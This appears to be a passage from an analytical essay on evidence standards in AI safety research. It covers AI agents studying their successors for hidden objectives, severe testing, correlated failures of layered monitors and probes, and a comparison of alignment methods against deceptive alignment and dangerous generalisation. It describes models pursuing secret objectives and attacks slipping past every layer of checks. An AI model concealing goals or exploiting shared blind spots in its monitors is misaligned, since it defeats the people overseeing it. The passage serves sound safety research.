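Perhaps AI systems will do the research that turns partly working schemes into reliable ones. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps study the next, and the results feed into an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own objectives. Developers release the new agents if the estimate is low enough.

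Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research, because the agents may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For instance, an agent might store a test for hidden objectives in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model under test. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check.

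Results are also hard to combine. Suppose that ten studies all suggest that a new system is honest, and that each had a 50% chance of doing so if the system were dishonest. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of dishonesty and treated the studies as independent would lower it to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make them look reassuring whether or not the system was honest. The right figure is then about 9%, even if each study reported its own findings correctly.

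Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel through this medium, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but developers who release a dangerous system because of a mistaken estimate may not get time to correct it.

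They worry less about the change from training to deployment, because developers can continue training on data from deployment. They worry more about the move from tasks people can judge to tasks people can't, because nobody can directly measure whether good performance has carried over.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a stricter standard of evidence, following the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. Researchers would treat every safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, meaning genuine attempts to refute it that a false claim would probably fail. Offering a model $100 to disobey was a much better test of whether it follows instructions than judging its history answers after training on Python, which was not a severe test. This is also why, in the earlier calculation, the scheme with only a 5% chance of passing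 provided such strong evidence when it passed.

Navaie also examined ten published papers on AI alignment in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, but that would still be low for a field that studies catastrophic risks.

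Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence for AI systems as the possible harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie doesn't propose a similar number for AI systems because nobody has the failure statistics to support one and the systems keep changing.

Navaie goes too far in suggesting that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. A pass can raise the probability of deception only if a deceptive system is more likely to pass than an honest one. That could happen if honest systems make mistakes that a deceptive one is careful to avoid. If both are equally likely to pass, a pass provides no evidence either way.

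Severe testing is difficult mainly because the most informative tests may require a system that doesn't exist yet, or conditions too dangerous to create. As a partial substitute, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents scientific problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, then checking whether non-experts with AI assistance can tell the right answers from convincing wrong ones. This would test oversight of difficult judgements against known answers, but only on work that an expert could already judge.

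### Do layers of protection fail together?

The usual response to imperfect schemes is to combine several. If four layers of protection each miss 10% of bad actions and their failures are independent, only 0.01% ($0.1^4$) of bad actions get past all four. But if the layers always miss the same actions, 10% still get through.

Even a small shared weakness can greatly increase the share of bad payments that gets past every layer. Suppose 1% of bad payments are of a kind that every layer misses, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer can still miss 10% overall, but the four together miss about 1%, a hundred times as many as fully independent layers would. If conditions change and that kind grows to 30% of bad payments, the four layers together will miss at least 30%.

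This could easily happen to the invoice company. It might use a model to review each payment, a second model from a different vendor, a program that matches bills to documents and a monthly audit by a person. If all four accept a supplier's usage report as proof of the hours it provided, an inflated report will get past them all. The company might not notice this shared weakness while most of its suppliers sell physical goods.

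Combining different kinds of check can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers together. But the researchers measured this on attacks they had already collected, and a new kind of attack might get past both the probe and the classifier.

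Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety methods and asked which of seven conditions could make each fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, partly because developers apply them to the same kind of model in similar ways. Debate and representation engineering, which changes internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty, are a better combination. In this analysis, debate could expose a deceptively aligned system that representation engineering would miss, and representation engineering avoids several of debate's weaknesses.

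But neither method protects against dangerous generalisation, where a system behaves well in training and differently in new situations. Six of the seven approaches have this weakness. The exception is a proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be considerably less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future. The comparison relies on their judgement rather than on experiments, and it leaves out monitoring and methods designed for distribution shift. Still, it suggests that combining today's training methods gives the least protection where conditions change, so additional safeguards need to come from elsewhere, such as a limit on payments or an overseer that can abstain.

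### What failures prove

People who claim that oversight is impossible should meet the same standard. In the calculation at the start, the researcher expected the scheme to fail 20% of the time if oversight at high capability is achievable and 40% of the time if it isn't, so a failure would raise her probability of impossibility from 50% to about 67%. But most early attempts at a hard problem fail, even when the problem is solvable. If she expected a new scheme to fail 90% of the time if oversight is achievable and 95% of the time if it isn't, a failure would raise her probability only to about 51%.

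Several of the failures above had specific causes that researchers could address. Using several weak teachers instead of one improved results on unfamiliar data, and AI agents closed most of the performance gap that remained after two people had worked on it for a week. Similarly, cryptographers found a well-founded form of program obfuscation only after years of failed attempts.

A failure is more informative if it persists as models and methods improve. The reward models that Clymer and colleagues tested may be an example, since larger ones did no better, on average, on the shifts designed to expose a wrong rule. But the largest had about 30 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with current models to see whether the pattern holds.
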